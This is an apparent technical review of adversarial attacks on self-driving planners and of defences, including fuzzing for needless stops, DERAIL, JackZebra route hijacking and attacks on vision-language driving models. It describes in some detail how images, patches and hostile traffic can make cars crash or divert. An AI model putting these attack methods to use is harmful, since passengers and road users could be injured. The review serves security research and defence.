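| Apollo | Traffic lights | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Traffic lights | A pedestrian leaving the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
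| Apollo | Stop sign | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Cars in other lanes | Emergency stop |

PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find each one again from a suitable starting scene, while a general-purpose fuzzer found none in 24 hours.

Wan and colleagues attribute eight of the nine vulnerabilities to excessive caution. At a stop sign, for example, Apollo waits for road users who arrived earlier, including bicycles up to five metres from the middle of a lane, so it can wait indefinitely for a parked bicycle. The other vulnerability is probably a coding error. Before passing a stationary vehicle, Apollo calculates how much of its view each object blocks, but it carries a value over from one object to the next, so it can treat two small boxes on opposite sides as one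 wide obstruction.

In a simulation with the complete Autoware system, the car stopped about ten metres before two roadside boxes and was still there half an hour later. The researchers also drove a real car by hand past a box and a rubbish bin beside a 3.5-metre lane, then ran Autoware on the recorded lidar data. It produced a stop decision for every frame. Autoware was not controlling the car in this test, but the result shows that the flaw also occurs with real sensor data.

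Commercial cars may have similar problems. Wan and colleagues cite a video of a Waymo car that got stuck for more than ten minutes because of traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. Remote operators tried to help twice but made things worse, and the company had to send a roadside team. The car's display showed its surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspect the planner was at fault, though Waymo had not published a cause.

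### Whether the flaws were fixed

All seven Apollo flaws were still present in version 6.0, the latest at the time of the study. It is unclear whether Baidu or the Autoware developers later fixed any of the nine flaws. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested Apollo 7.0 with a different fuzzer but did not repeat the nine PlanFuzz scenes.

Their results suggest that needless stops remained common in Apollo. Each test added one other car travelling in the same direction, and the fuzzer looked for collisions, cars that stayed stationary too long and failures to complete a journey or an emergency manoeuvre. It found 520 failures in 20,635 tests, and the researchers traced these failures to 15 causes. At most 113 of the failures were collisions, while at least 156 involved a car that stopped and did not start again.

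In one case, Apollo could not change lanes because the centres of two neighbouring lanes were 3.88 metres apart and its limit was 3.80 metres. In another, the car planned a new route just after its front had crossed the stop line at a stop sign. Apollo represents the line as a virtual wall, which it removes only in stop-sign mode. The new route switched Apollo to ordinary lane following, so the wall stayed and the car never moved.

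Kim and colleagues wrote patches for four of the 15 causes, including these two. The patches eliminated the failures and the researchers noticed no side effects, although tests with only one other car might miss some. They did not patch other causes, partly because changing how Apollo optimises its path could create new failures.

### Cars that cut in or block the way

Researchers use hostile traffic to test whether a planner is cautious enough. Software controls a nearby car and makes it cut in, brake suddenly or block the way. Unlike a car driven to mislead the forecast, this car actually enters the ego vehicle's path. Its movements have to be plausible, because researchers can't learn how a planner would handle real traffic from a crash with a car that jumps sideways.

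Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, published closed-loop tests of this kind in December 2025. They tested two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD, on more than 500 traffic scenes from Waymo's public motion dataset. The planner drove each scene twice. In the first run, the other vehicles followed their recorded paths and the simulator stored the ego vehicle's trajectory. A prediction model then proposed 32 trajectories for a nearby car, and in the second run that car followed the one with the highest score:

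score = p × cᵘ × e^(−w × J)

c = γ^(t − 1)

Here p is the probability that the prediction model assigns to the trajectory, J measures how jerky the trajectory is, and t is the time step at which it would first hit the ego vehicle's stored trajectory. The constant γ is between 0 and 1, so earlier collisions score higher. The weight u sets the importance of an early collision, and w sets the importance of smooth driving.

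Suppose γ is 0.9 and both weights are 1. A smooth trajectory with p = 0.20, J = 0.1 and a collision at step 11 scores about 0.063. A violent swerve with p = 0.05, J = 0.8 and a collision at step 3 scores about 0.018. The method chooses the smooth trajectory, although its collision comes later.

| Measure | UniAD, recorded traffic | UniAD, hostile traffic | VAD, recorded traffic | VAD, hostile traffic |
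|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes completed | 87% | 40% | 81% | 41% |
| Average share of route completed | 91% | 68% | 85% | 65% |
| Overall driving score, from 0 to 1 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

VAD's comfort score stayed almost perfect in hostile traffic, which suggests VAD rarely braked or swerved hard to avoid a collision. In one scene Geng and colleagues describe, it took no evasive action as the other car approached. UniAD began to turn away but still crashed.

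The planners may not have detected the traffic correctly. Their camera views came from an image generator, and UniAD's object-detection score was 18.5 on such images, compared with 37.9 on real ones. Poor images can't fully explain the drop in the planners' performance, because they did much better in recorded traffic with images from the same generator. But the images may have made a car that was cutting in harder to detect.

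A more serious problem is that the study does not show how many of the collisions a good planner could have avoided.

### Fault and avoidability

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and a car cuts in at a steady 9 m/s, so the gap closes at 6 m/s. The gap shrinks by 3 metres during the half second the ego vehicle takes to respond, and by another 3 metres during the second it then needs to match the other car's speed by braking at 6 m/s². If the car cuts in 4 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, even a perfect planner will hit it, but a collision after a cut-in 10 metres ahead suggests a fault in the planner.

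A test that counts avoidable and unavoidable collisions equally could rank planners by how often they faced impossible situations. It could also mislead developers into making a planner more cautious to prevent crashes that no planner could have avoided at that point. A collision in which another car hits the ego vehicle from behind is usually just as poor a measure of the planner's performance.

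*Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents OMEGA, a method intended to produce more informative collisions. The combined system, Nexus-Ω, adds OMEGA to Nexus, a model that turns random noise into traffic resembling recorded driving. At each step of this process, OMEGA corrects the trajectories so that vehicles move like real cars, stay on the road and avoid one another. It limits the size of each correction to keep the traffic realistic.

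Nexus-Ω models hostile traffic as a game between the ego vehicle and an attacker. The ego vehicle tries to maximise Jᵉ, a measure of how natural and smooth its driving is, while avoiding a collision. The attacker tries to maximise Jᵃ − α × Jᵉ, where Jᵃ is the same measure for its own driving and α sets the attacker's aggressiveness. The two take turns adjusting their trajectories. The ego vehicle only has to avoid collisions for which it would be responsible, so the attacker gains little by hitting it from behind. To target a particular planner, Nexus-Ω feeds that planner's intended trajectory into the game.

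They then sorted collisions using the responsibility rules of nuPlan, a planning benchmark built on recorded driving. The table shows the share of scenes with each type of collision for two simple planners, one that repeats the recorded path and one that keeps a constant velocity.

| Planner | Traffic | Ego vehicle at fault | Ego vehicle not at fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded path | Recorded | 0.02% | 0.97% | 0.99% |
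| Recorded path | Hostile | 19.50% | 4.47% | 23.97% |
| Constant velocity | Recorded | 8.00% | 10.35% | 18.35% |
| Constant velocity | Hostile | 17.25% | 6.34% | 23.59% |

The constant-velocity planner's total collisions rose by less than a third, but those in which it was at fault more than doubled. Li and colleagues also tested IDM, a standard formula for following the car ahead. In recorded traffic, IDM collided in about 10 per cent of scenes but was at fault in only 1.3 per cent, so the total alone greatly overstates how dangerous it was.

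These results are better evidence about the generator than about modern planners, because two of the planners can't react to other cars at all and IDM only adjusts its speed. Generating eight seconds of traffic takes about five seconds, and the researchers have yet to build the method into a closed-loop simulator. The generated traffic is not always plausible. In a more general test of hostile traffic, at least one vehicle left the road in 16 per cent of scenes, although other methods based on Nexus did worse, at 27 to 45 per cent.

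Fault is also different from avoidability. Under a rule that the rear car is at fault, the ego vehicle would be at fault for hitting a car that cut in 4 metres ahead, even if it could not have avoided the collision. In other cases, the ego vehicle might not be at fault but could easily have avoided the collision by slowing down. A better test would also check whether any drivable trajectory could have prevented the collision.

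### The cost of caution

A planner that keeps more distance and brakes earlier will hit fewer cars that cut in, but it will stop more often for things that pose no danger. In the example of the boxes, halving Apollo's buffer to 0.2 metres would leave at least 2.3 metres of the lane free, so the car would drive on. The smaller buffer would give less protection if the detector misplaced a box or the car drifted sideways.

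Wan and colleagues warn that reducing such margins could make driving less safe, since engineers may have tuned them carefully. Qi Alfred Chen, a member of the team, told UC Irvine (2022) that he understands why manufacturers prefer caution after fatal crashes. The researchers suggest margins that depend on speed. A car could then drive slowly past the boxes, so an attacker could delay it but not block the road. Independent emergency braking might also make smaller margins acceptable.

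Developers need to test for both collisions and excessive caution, because a planner that never moves would pass a test that counts only at-fault collisions, and one that never stops would pass PlanFuzz. After reducing a safety margin, a developer should repeat the tests with hostile traffic. After increasing one, the developer should repeat the tests with harmless objects.

Another option is to keep the cautious stop but give the car a way to recover from it. Apollo's documentation describes replanning the route after a long wait, but Kim and colleagues found that the software did not do this when a stationary vehicle blocked the lane near a junction. Recovery can also be dangerous, since Waymo's cars have stopped for school buses and then driven on too early. The planner therefore needs evidence that it is safe to continue, in addition to a timer.

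## Attacks on planners that learn to drive from camera images

In the PlanFuzz tests, the Apollo and Autoware planners received the exact position of every box and car. An end-to-end planner works from camera images instead, so anything that changes those images can change its plan.

In a modular system, a change to an image affects the plan only if it changes the detector's output, such as the box around a van. In an end-to-end planner, the trajectory depends on every pixel through one continuous calculation, so a white-box attacker can follow the gradient from the planned path back to the image.

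An image that looks normal can produce a very different plan because the effects of many small changes can add up. An image of 1,600 by 900 pixels has 1.44 million of them. If a barely visible change to each pixel moved the end of the plan a thousandth of a millimetre to the left, changing them all would move it by about 1.4 metres. Real networks don't add up effects this neatly.

### Planners that output numbers directly

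Early attacks targeted planners that output a steering angle, a speed or a series of positions. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026; first published in a journal in 2024) attacked three such networks. It computed one faint pattern for a whole video clip and added it to every frame to try to make the car steer right and speed up at the same time.

On seven simulated clips, the pattern changed the steering output of a network called CILRS by 29.2 degrees on average and its speed output by 22.3 km/h. On seven real clips, it changed the outputs of another network, MotionTransformer, by 3.5 degrees and 11.0 km/h. The researchers suggest that MotionTransformer was less affected because it also uses a record of movement between frames, which they did not alter.

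The clips had 15 to 66 frames, and the researchers tested each pattern on the same frames they had used to compute it. To do the same, a real attacker would need footage of the drive before it happened. The tests were also open-loop.

Other researchers attacked UniAD, which has separate internal stages for tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning. As Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, this module-wise attack adds noise where one stage passes its results to the next, so errors accumulate on the way to the plan. An attacker would have to change numbers inside the running software, so the method is more useful for testing than for attacking a car.

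*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) adds such noise during training as a defence. Under six standard attacks, the original VAD model's error score ranged from 0.93 to 1.35, and the retrained model's ranged from 0.89 to 1.24. Without an attack, retraining raised the error from 0.73 to 1.08, an increase more than three times as large as the biggest improvement under attack (0.11).

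### Planners that choose from fixed candidates

Many newer planners don't calculate a single path directly. They score a fixed set of candidate trajectories and choose the one with the highest score. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, describe an attack on this choice, called DERAIL. The four planners they tested all work in much the same way:

1. A neural network converts the camera images into a feature map, a grid of numbers that describes the scene from above.
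2. The planner takes a set of candidate trajectories that is the same for every scene. One of the four, DiffusionDrive, has 20 and adjusts them slightly to fit the scene. The others, three versions of a planner called GTRS, have between 4,096 and 16,384.
3. Another part of the network, the scoring head, uses the feature map to give each candidate a score.
4. The planner outputs the candidate with the highest score, and no separate check follows.

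An attack on a planner that outputs a steering angle usually has to push the angle gradually. With fixed candidates, a tiny change in the scores can replace the whole plan. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and a van is standing 25 metres ahead. The planner has three candidates for the next four seconds, with these invented scores:

| Candidate | Distance covered | Score, original image | Score, altered image |
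|---|---|---|---|
| Brake to a stop behind the van | 20 m | 2.00 | 1.94 |
| Continue straight at the same speed | 40 m | 1.90 | 1.96 |
| Slow down and steer around the van | 30 m | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The planner brakes when given the original image. The scores for braking and continuing differ by only 0.10, so lowering one by 0.06 and raising the other by the same amount is enough to make the car drive into the van.

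The attacker still has to find a change to the image that moves the scores this way. The gradient of the planner's final output is no help, because most small changes to the image leave the highest-scoring candidate the same. The output doesn't move at all until it suddenly jumps. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore replace the choice, during the search only, with a weighted average of all the candidates. The weights come from a formula called softmax:

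weight of a candidate = e^(β × its score) / sum of e^(β × score) over all candidates

The constant β sets how strongly the highest score dominates. With β = 1, the three candidates have weights of 44, 40 and 16 per cent for the original image, and the average distance covered is 29.6 metres. For the altered image, the average is 30.1 metres. The average path changes slightly whenever a score changes, so the attacker can follow its gradient. Because no car would drive the average path, the attacker can then give the altered image to the real planner and see which candidate it chooses.

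The paper also derives a condition for a switch. If an altered image can change any score by at most s, the planner can switch to a dangerous candidate only if 2 × s is larger than the margin, because the attacker can at most lower one score by s and raise the other by s. This condition is only necessary, though the paper presents it as sufficient. A limit on how far the scores can move doesn't guarantee that they will move that far in the direction the attacker needs, so the evidence that margins are small enough to exploit has to come from the experiments.

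### DERAIL's results

DERAIL searches for images that make the average path go further forward, drift sideways or change speed abruptly. In the main tests, the attacker had full knowledge of the planner and could change each pixel of the front camera's image by about 3 per cent of its range. Bouzidi and colleagues used the NAVSIM benchmark and counted only collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault.

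| Planner | Candidates | Collisions, original images | Collisions, altered images | Off-road, original images | Off-road, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | 1.0% | 38.4% | 2.0% | 32.0% |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 11.3% | 50.7% | 3.5% | 60.4% |
| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 9.5% | 45.0% | 0.4% | 47.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 7.9% | 25.8% | 1.0% | 10.5% |

The paper's conclusion gives the highest collision rate as 60.4 per cent, but that is GTRS-DP's off-road rate.

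An attack's goal mattered as much as the size of its changes to the image. With the same pixel limit, an attack that tried to make the image features as different as possible left DiffusionDrive's collision rate at 1.0 per cent, while one that maximised the planner's training error raised it to 21.0 per cent. Large changes inside the network are harmless if the planner still gives the safe candidate path the highest score.

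Bouzidi and colleagues argue that a planner with a large set of candidate trajectories is easier to attack because many dangerous ones score close to the best. Their results don't fit this well, since GTRS-Dense has the most candidates and had the fewest collisions under attack. In a very large set, the trajectories that score closest to the chosen one may be nearly identical to it, so switching to one of them would do no harm.

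GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also estimate each candidate's risk of collision and of leaving the road, and include both in its score. This may have helped GTRS-Dense, but GTRS-Aug still crashed in 45 per cent of scenes. The estimates come from neural networks that use the same feature map as the rest of the planner, so an altered image can corrupt them too. The researchers recommend a safety filter that checks the chosen trajectory using geometry instead of neural networks.

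To alter the camera signal, an attacker would have to break into the car's electronics. With that much access, the attacker could also freeze or replace the picture, so subtle changes are mainly useful for avoiding detection. Computing a new change took one or two seconds per frame, too slow for a moving car, but the attacker could prepare a single pattern in advance. In a smaller set of scenes, DiffusionDrive's collision rate was 34.7 per cent with the same pattern on every frame, compared with 44.3 per cent with changes computed frame by frame. For GTRS-Dense, the figures were 15.2 and 37.3 per cent.

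An adversarial patch on another vehicle would require no access to the car. The researchers simulated this by pasting a patch onto the nearest suitable vehicle in the front camera's image, and compared it with a patch of random colours:

| Planner | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, random patch | Collisions, DERAIL patch | "Success", random patch | "Success", DERAIL patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
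| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 44.8% | 68.7% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 55.2% | 61.2% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% | 47.8% | 50.8% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 41.8% | 52.2% |

The attack success rates in the last two columns are almost meaningless because an attack counts as successful if it lowers the driving score by any amount, which a random patch does about half the time by chance. The collision rates are more informative and show a serious effect on DiffusionDrive, a moderate one on GTRS-Aug and little change for GTRS-DP.

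Even these collision rates may be higher than a real patch would cause. The researchers computed a separate patch for each recorded drive and tested it on the same drive. They pasted the patches into the images digitally, so they didn't test how well a printed patch would work despite glare, dirt or the camera's processing. The patch covered half the width and half the height of a vehicle between 5 and 10 metres away, which is close in moving traffic.

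NAVSIM simulates the self-driving car following one plan to its end while other road users repeat their recorded movements. Other drivers can't brake or swerve to avoid the car. The car can't replan to correct its course either, so the tests don't show how much replanning would help.

An attacker without access to the planner would have much less success. Patterns computed for DiffusionDrive had almost no effect on the GTRS planners, and vice versa. The two designs use different image networks and shrink camera images to different sizes, which changes how much of a fine pattern survives. Some of the effect carried over between versions of GTRS, which share more of their design. A pattern computed for GTRS-DP raised GTRS-Dense's collision rate from 6.3 to 10.1 per cent, while one computed for GTRS-Dense itself raised it to 20.3 per cent.

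Simple image filters gave uneven protection. Smoothing the images cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate under attack from 44.3 to 27.2 per cent. For GTRS-DP and GTRS-Dense, the collision rate stayed about the same or rose slightly.

### Diverting a car from its route

An attacker may want the car to drive normally but go to the wrong place. A robber, for example, might want to divert a passenger or a cash delivery to a quiet street. JackZebra, the route-hijacking attack in *Beyond Crash*, shows its images on a screen at the back of the attacker's car.

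The researchers tested JackZebra in closed loop in the CARLA simulator against two planners. TCP is a fairly small neural network, and SimLingo is built on a vision-language model. For each of 13 ordinary routes, the researchers created three false routes with different turns at one, two or three junctions. An attack counted as a success if the car came within about six metres of the attacker's chosen destination before a time limit.

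| Junctions on the false route | SimLingo diverted | TCP diverted |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Two | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Three | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The total was 34 of 39 for both planners. The paper attributes most of the failures to the surroundings, such as traffic lights that interfered with the attacking car's position or roads too narrow for the manoeuvre, and some to simulator crashes. Longer routes give the victim more chances to return to its original course, so the success rate would probably fall further on a drive across a city.

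The diverted cars mostly drove normally. They ran no red lights, and they braked hard less often than cars that followed the same routes without an attack. But they broke the rule at two of five stop signs, where they stopped behind the attacking car and not again at the line. On one route, the attack worked fully in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and light. Heavy rain and reflections from a low sun weakened it.

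A filter that smooths areas of unusually strong contrast reduced the number of successful diversions on one-junction routes from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14. This overstates the filter's effect, because in the four additional failed diversions the car still followed 98 or 99 per cent of the false route and missed only the end.

The attack also worked on versions of TCP that the researchers had not used to prepare the images. On four routes, cars running these versions followed 79 to 100 per cent of the false route. All the versions use the same type of image network, so the result is consistent with DERAIL's failure to transfer between unrelated designs. An attack might still work after a software update, but not on an unknown planner.

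The physical test was much more limited. It used small model cars indoors, and the victim car's instructions were always to go straight. In one room, the images made the car steer 20.5 degrees to the left on average and later 13.1 degrees to the right. In another room, it steered 10.0 degrees to the right. The attacker could control the steering, but the trials did not test whether the attacker could divert the car from a planned route, because it had none.

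A full-size car's positioning system should also show that it has missed a turn, and a robotaxi company could raise an alarm if a car kept leaving its planned route. The researchers suggest that future defences compare camera images with maps, satellite positions and motion sensors, but they tested only the image filter.

### Vision-language driving models

A planner built on a vision-language model can use general knowledge about traffic and describe its reasons in words. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), such models show promise in unexpected situations, but their resistance to adversarial patches remains a major concern. The JackZebra results support that concern, since SimLingo's language model gave it no apparent advantage over TCP, a much simpler planner.

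Attackers can also exploit a model's use of language. A model that can read may respond to the words on a sign or lorry as well as to the object's shape. Zeng and colleagues describe two earlier attacks on the link between images and language. ADvLM computes image changes that keep working when the wording of the instruction varies. CAD uses misleading content to disrupt the model's reasoning, but it is less effective when the attacker has to prepare it on a different model from the one being attacked.

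The Adversarial Flow Matching attack is designed to be hard to see. Ordinary pixel noise can leave visible grain, so this attack instead passes the image through an image generator and makes small changes to the generator's internal representation, which produces smoother alterations. The attacker needs the gradients of the planner's vision network, but not the rest of the planner.

In open-loop tests, the attack succeeded on 87 per cent of SimLingo's daytime images and 86 per cent of its night-time images. An attack counted as successful if the planned path led to a collision, left the road or deviated too far from the lane. Projected gradient descent succeeded on 95 and 97 per cent respectively, but its changes were easier to see.

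Zeng and colleagues then ran SimLingo on ten closed-loop routes and altered one frame in every ten. The table compares their attack with projected gradient descent and NCF, an attack that changes the colours in an image. The last column gives the similarity to the original image, where 1 means identical.

| Attack | Route completed | Off-road rate | Average collisions | Routes where the car got stuck | Similarity |
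|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0% | – |
| Projected gradient descent | 23% | 16% | 2.4 | 70% | 0.56 |
| NCF | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% | 0.91 |
| Adversarial Flow Matching | 17% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% | 0.96 |

With NCF, the car never set off, so NCF appears to be the strongest attack if route completion is the only measure. Adversarial Flow Matching let the car drive further but was more dangerous, because the car often left the road. It caused fewer collisions than projected gradient descent, so its main advantage is that people would be less likely to notice the changes to the images.

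Preparing each altered image took almost seven seconds on a powerful graphics card. The simulator could be paused while this happened, but a real car would have kept moving. Zeng and colleagues suggest altering only a few critical frames or printing patches in advance, but they tested neither on a real car.

They also conclude that an attacker needs to know only that the planner contains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their transfer results don't support such a broad claim. Images prepared for SimLingo succeeded against another planner, TransFuser, in only 13 per cent of cases. Images prepared for TransFuser succeeded against SimLingo in 47 per cent of cases, but all six attacks they compared in this direction scored between 45 and 51 per cent. One of them, NCF, was more successful against SimLingo with images prepared for TransFuser (45 per cent) than with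 images prepared for SimLingo itself (25 to 32 per cent). The two sets of figures evidently come from conditions too different to compare, and much of the 47 per cent may have little to do with the particular attack.

### Detecting altered camera images

A car could also check its camera images before planning from them. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) first measured how much damage three kinds of interference could do. One uses sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. Another uses electromagnetic signals to add coloured strips. The third alters the pixels so that object detectors report things that aren't there. The researchers simulated all three in CARLA without using any knowledge of the planners they attacked.

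Continuous blur reduced TransFuser's driving score from 100 to 0.13. Blurring one frame in four reduced it to 18, and blurring one in eleven, or about two images per second at 20 frames a second, reduced it to 36. Another planner, InterFuser, scored 74 without an attack and 1.5, 26 and 70 under the same three conditions. InterFuser's additional safety controller probably helped, but the planner also stopped so often in normal traffic that it ran out of time.

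The scores for the other two kinds of interference are less reliable. With coloured strips, TransFuser twice drove perfectly under medium or strong interference but did badly when it was weaker or less frequent. InterFuser sometimes scored higher with interference than without it. All the results come from one 1.1-kilometre route, where a single collision cuts the score by at least a third. The timing of a bad image relative to the traffic can therefore matter more than the strength of the interference.

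Sahu and colleagues then built a detector, also called AD², that checks the camera images for inconsistencies. The left, front and right cameras have overlapping views, so their images should match where they overlap, and two successive images from one camera should differ only slightly. The detector correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as normal or as one of the three attacks. It is small and takes a fraction of a millisecond, so a car could run it on every frame.

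The perfect score applies only to the kinds of attack used to train the detector, though the test used a different route. Two other methods in the comparison, trained only on normal images, detected the blur but couldn't distinguish the other two attacks from normal images. This suggests that an unfamiliar attack would be much harder to detect. The researchers also assumed that the attacker didn't know about the detector. They argue that evading it with sound or electromagnetic signals would require impractical precision, but an attacker who alters the pixels directly wouldn't face that difficulty.

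A patch or screen on another vehicle poses a different problem for this kind of check. It is a real object, so every camera that can see it records the same thing, and it moves smoothly from one frame to the next. The images would be consistent even if the pattern misled the planner.

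## Making the forecast harder to mislead

The attacker's car really does drive the adversarial trajectory, so comparing camera images can't expose the attack, and the predictor itself has to handle the misleading input. Researchers have tried changing how the predictor is trained, smoothing the trajectories it receives, looking for abnormal ones and averaging many forecasts. Almost all driving happens without an attacker, so a defence that makes ordinary forecasts much worse could cause more crashes than it prevents.

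### Augmentation and trajectory smoothing

Recorded trajectories are mostly smooth, so a predictor's training data contains few of the irregular shifts found in adversarial trajectories. Data augmentation adds such shifts to some of the training examples. Zhang and colleagues did this in their 2022 study by moving positions at random within the limits they had set for the attacker.

Trajectory smoothing removes the irregularities before the predictor receives them. Suppose a smoother averages each position with its two neighbours. If an attacker shifts one position by 0.3 metres, the largest shift left after smoothing is 0.1 metres. But an attacker who knows about the smoother can shift three positions in a row by 0.3 metres, and the middle one keeps its full shift. The researchers therefore gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence and computed the attack with the smoother in place.

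These are their average results for three predictors on Apolloscape:

| Defence | Error under attack | Error without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, plus smoothing in training and use | −26% | +11% |
| Smoothing in use only | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing in use, only for trajectories that look abnormal | −12% | +6% |

Smoothing trajectories only at prediction time reduced accuracy because the predictors had been trained on unsmoothed ones. The benefits of each defence also depended on the model. Augmentation alone cut Trajectron++'s error under attack by 24 per cent, while smoothing worked well on FQA.

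A reduction of this size may not prevent a dangerous plan. In the earlier scene where a car alongside the ego vehicle seemed to be changing lanes, augmentation and smoothing reduced the leftward error from 1.27 to 0.91 metres. The forecast still crossed the ego vehicle's path, although the braking required fell from 12 to 6 m/s². In the earlier example with a car following 15 metres behind, braking at 6 m/s² caused a rear-end collision.

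### Adversarial training

Random shifts seldom expose a model's worst weaknesses, so adversarial training uses shifts computed to cause the largest error. An inner step keeps the model fixed and searches for the most damaging shift within a set limit, usually by projected gradient descent. An outer step then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error that shift causes. The two steps alternate throughout training because each adjustment can remove one weakness and create another.

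*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) found that plain adversarial training works poorly on predictors that generate several possible futures. These models draw random numbers, which makes the gradient unreliable, so the search for attacks during training finds only weak ones and the model learns to resist only those. The paper's method, RobustTraj, replaces the random draw with the most likely value during the search. It also trains on unaltered trajectories, limits how much an attack can change the model's internal summary of past motion, and adds realistic trajectories generated with a bicycle model.

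The table shows average displacement error (ADE) for AgentFormer on nuScenes, using the best of five forecasts. The results for the two attack limits come from separate training runs, so the defended models have a separate normal error for each limit.

| Training | Normal ADE | ADE, shifts up to 0.5 m | Normal ADE | ADE, shifts up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 m | 5.09 m | 1.86 m | 8.57 m |
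| 2022 augmentation and smoothing | 2.17 m | 4.14 m | 2.13 m | 6.62 m |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.52 m | 3.81 m | 2.56 m | 6.81 m |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 m | 2.73 m | 1.95 m | 2.86 m |

With the half-metre limit, RobustTraj cut the error under attack by 46 per cent and raised the normal error by about 3 per cent. With the one-metre limit, the figures were 67 and 5 per cent. The altered positions did not have to form a path that a car could drive, so the errors without RobustTraj are probably larger than a real driver could cause.

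Cao and colleagues also connected the predictor to a planner. Attacks caused ten collisions when the planner used the ordinary model and none when it used RobustTraj. Ten is a small number, but a drop in collisions is more useful evidence than a lower ADE alone.

In 2023, Jiao, Liu and colleagues, in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, added information about what the attacked car is doing. Their model has to work out the car's time gap to the vehicle ahead and whether it is going straight, left or right. If an attack makes a car that is going straight look as if it is turning, training gives extra weight to correcting that mistake. These are the results for attacks that maximise ADE:

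| Dataset | Normal ADE, before and after | ADE under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | 1.43 m, 1.75 m (+22%) | 5.17 m, 3.51 m (−32%) |
| Argoverse 2 | 0.79 m, 1.20 m (+52%) | 4.52 m, 2.67 m (−41%) |
| Apolloscape | 1.78 m, 1.87 m (+5%) | 3.93 m, 2.90 m (−26%) |

The paper reports a reduction of 32 to 73 per cent across all its attacks, but that range leaves out its Apolloscape figure of 26 per cent. A 52 per cent rise in error on normal scenes would be hard to accept in a car. Blending normal and attacked scenes during training lowered that rise to 35 per cent, but also cut the reduction under attack on Argoverse 2 from 41 to 26 per cent.

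The defence also worked less well against kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. On Argoverse 1, attacks along the road caused an error of 3.78 metres before adversarial training. Training against those attacks reduced the error to 1.30 metres, but training against sideways attacks reduced it only to 2.52 metres.

Newer results for predictors are scarce, and Schumann and colleagues still described work on countermeasures as limited in March 2026. Some recent work trains the planner instead. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) fine-tunes a planner against generated hostile traffic and reports a similar trade-off, in which stronger settings improve the worst cases but make ordinary driving worse. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that three kinds of model, all accurate on normal traffic at junctions, differed in how sensitive they were to attack.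 Developers therefore can't infer robustness from accuracy on normal traffic.

### Detecting abnormal trajectories

Zhang and colleagues smoothed only the trajectories whose acceleration varied by more than a set amount (third row of the first table). This rule flagged 88 per cent of attacks but also 27 per cent of normal trajectories.

The false alarms matter more than these percentages suggest, because attacks would be rare. Suppose one trajectory in 10,000 is hostile. Among 10,000 trajectories, the rule would produce on average:

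real alarms = 1 × 0.88 = 0.88

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.27 ≈ 2,700

Only about one alarm in 3,070 would be real. A car tracking 20 vehicles would have about five of them flagged at any time. For half the alarms to be real, the rule could flag no more than one normal trajectory in about 11,000.

Such a detector is useful only if the car's response to an alarm does little harm. Smoothing the flagged trajectories raised the error in normal cases by only 6 per cent, but braking for every flagged vehicle would make the car undrivable.

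Learned detectors are more accurate. *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories* (Jiao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compares several that also use the map and the surrounding traffic. One learns from labelled attacks to tell them apart from normal driving. Another trains only on normal driving. It compresses and reconstructs each trajectory, and flags those with a large reconstruction error as suspicious. The table compares them with a simple classifier that uses only acceleration, for attacks on Argoverse 1 meant to cause a large prediction error in any direction. The precision figures are calculated from the paper's F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of attacks caught.

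| Detector | Ranking score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Share of alarms that were real when catching 80% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration only | 0.63 | 37% |
| Reconstruction, trained on normal driving | 0.81 | 55% |
| Trained on labelled attacks | 0.93 | 82% |

The ranking score is the chance that the detector rates a random attacked trajectory as more suspicious than a random normal one. The score does not depend on how rare attacks are, so a detector with a high score can still raise many false alarms.

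The precision of 82 per cent also depends on attacks being common in the test data. Detectors that were little better than guessing were right in just over a quarter of their alarms, which suggests that about a quarter of the trajectories were attacks. If so, the best detector flagged about 6 per cent of normal trajectories. If only one trajectory in 10,000 were an attack, about one in 730 of that detector's alarms would be real. That proportion is four times better than the 2022 rule's, but there would still be far too many false alarms to justify braking.

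When the labelled-attack detector trained only on sideways attacks, its precision on the broader attacks fell to 62 per cent.

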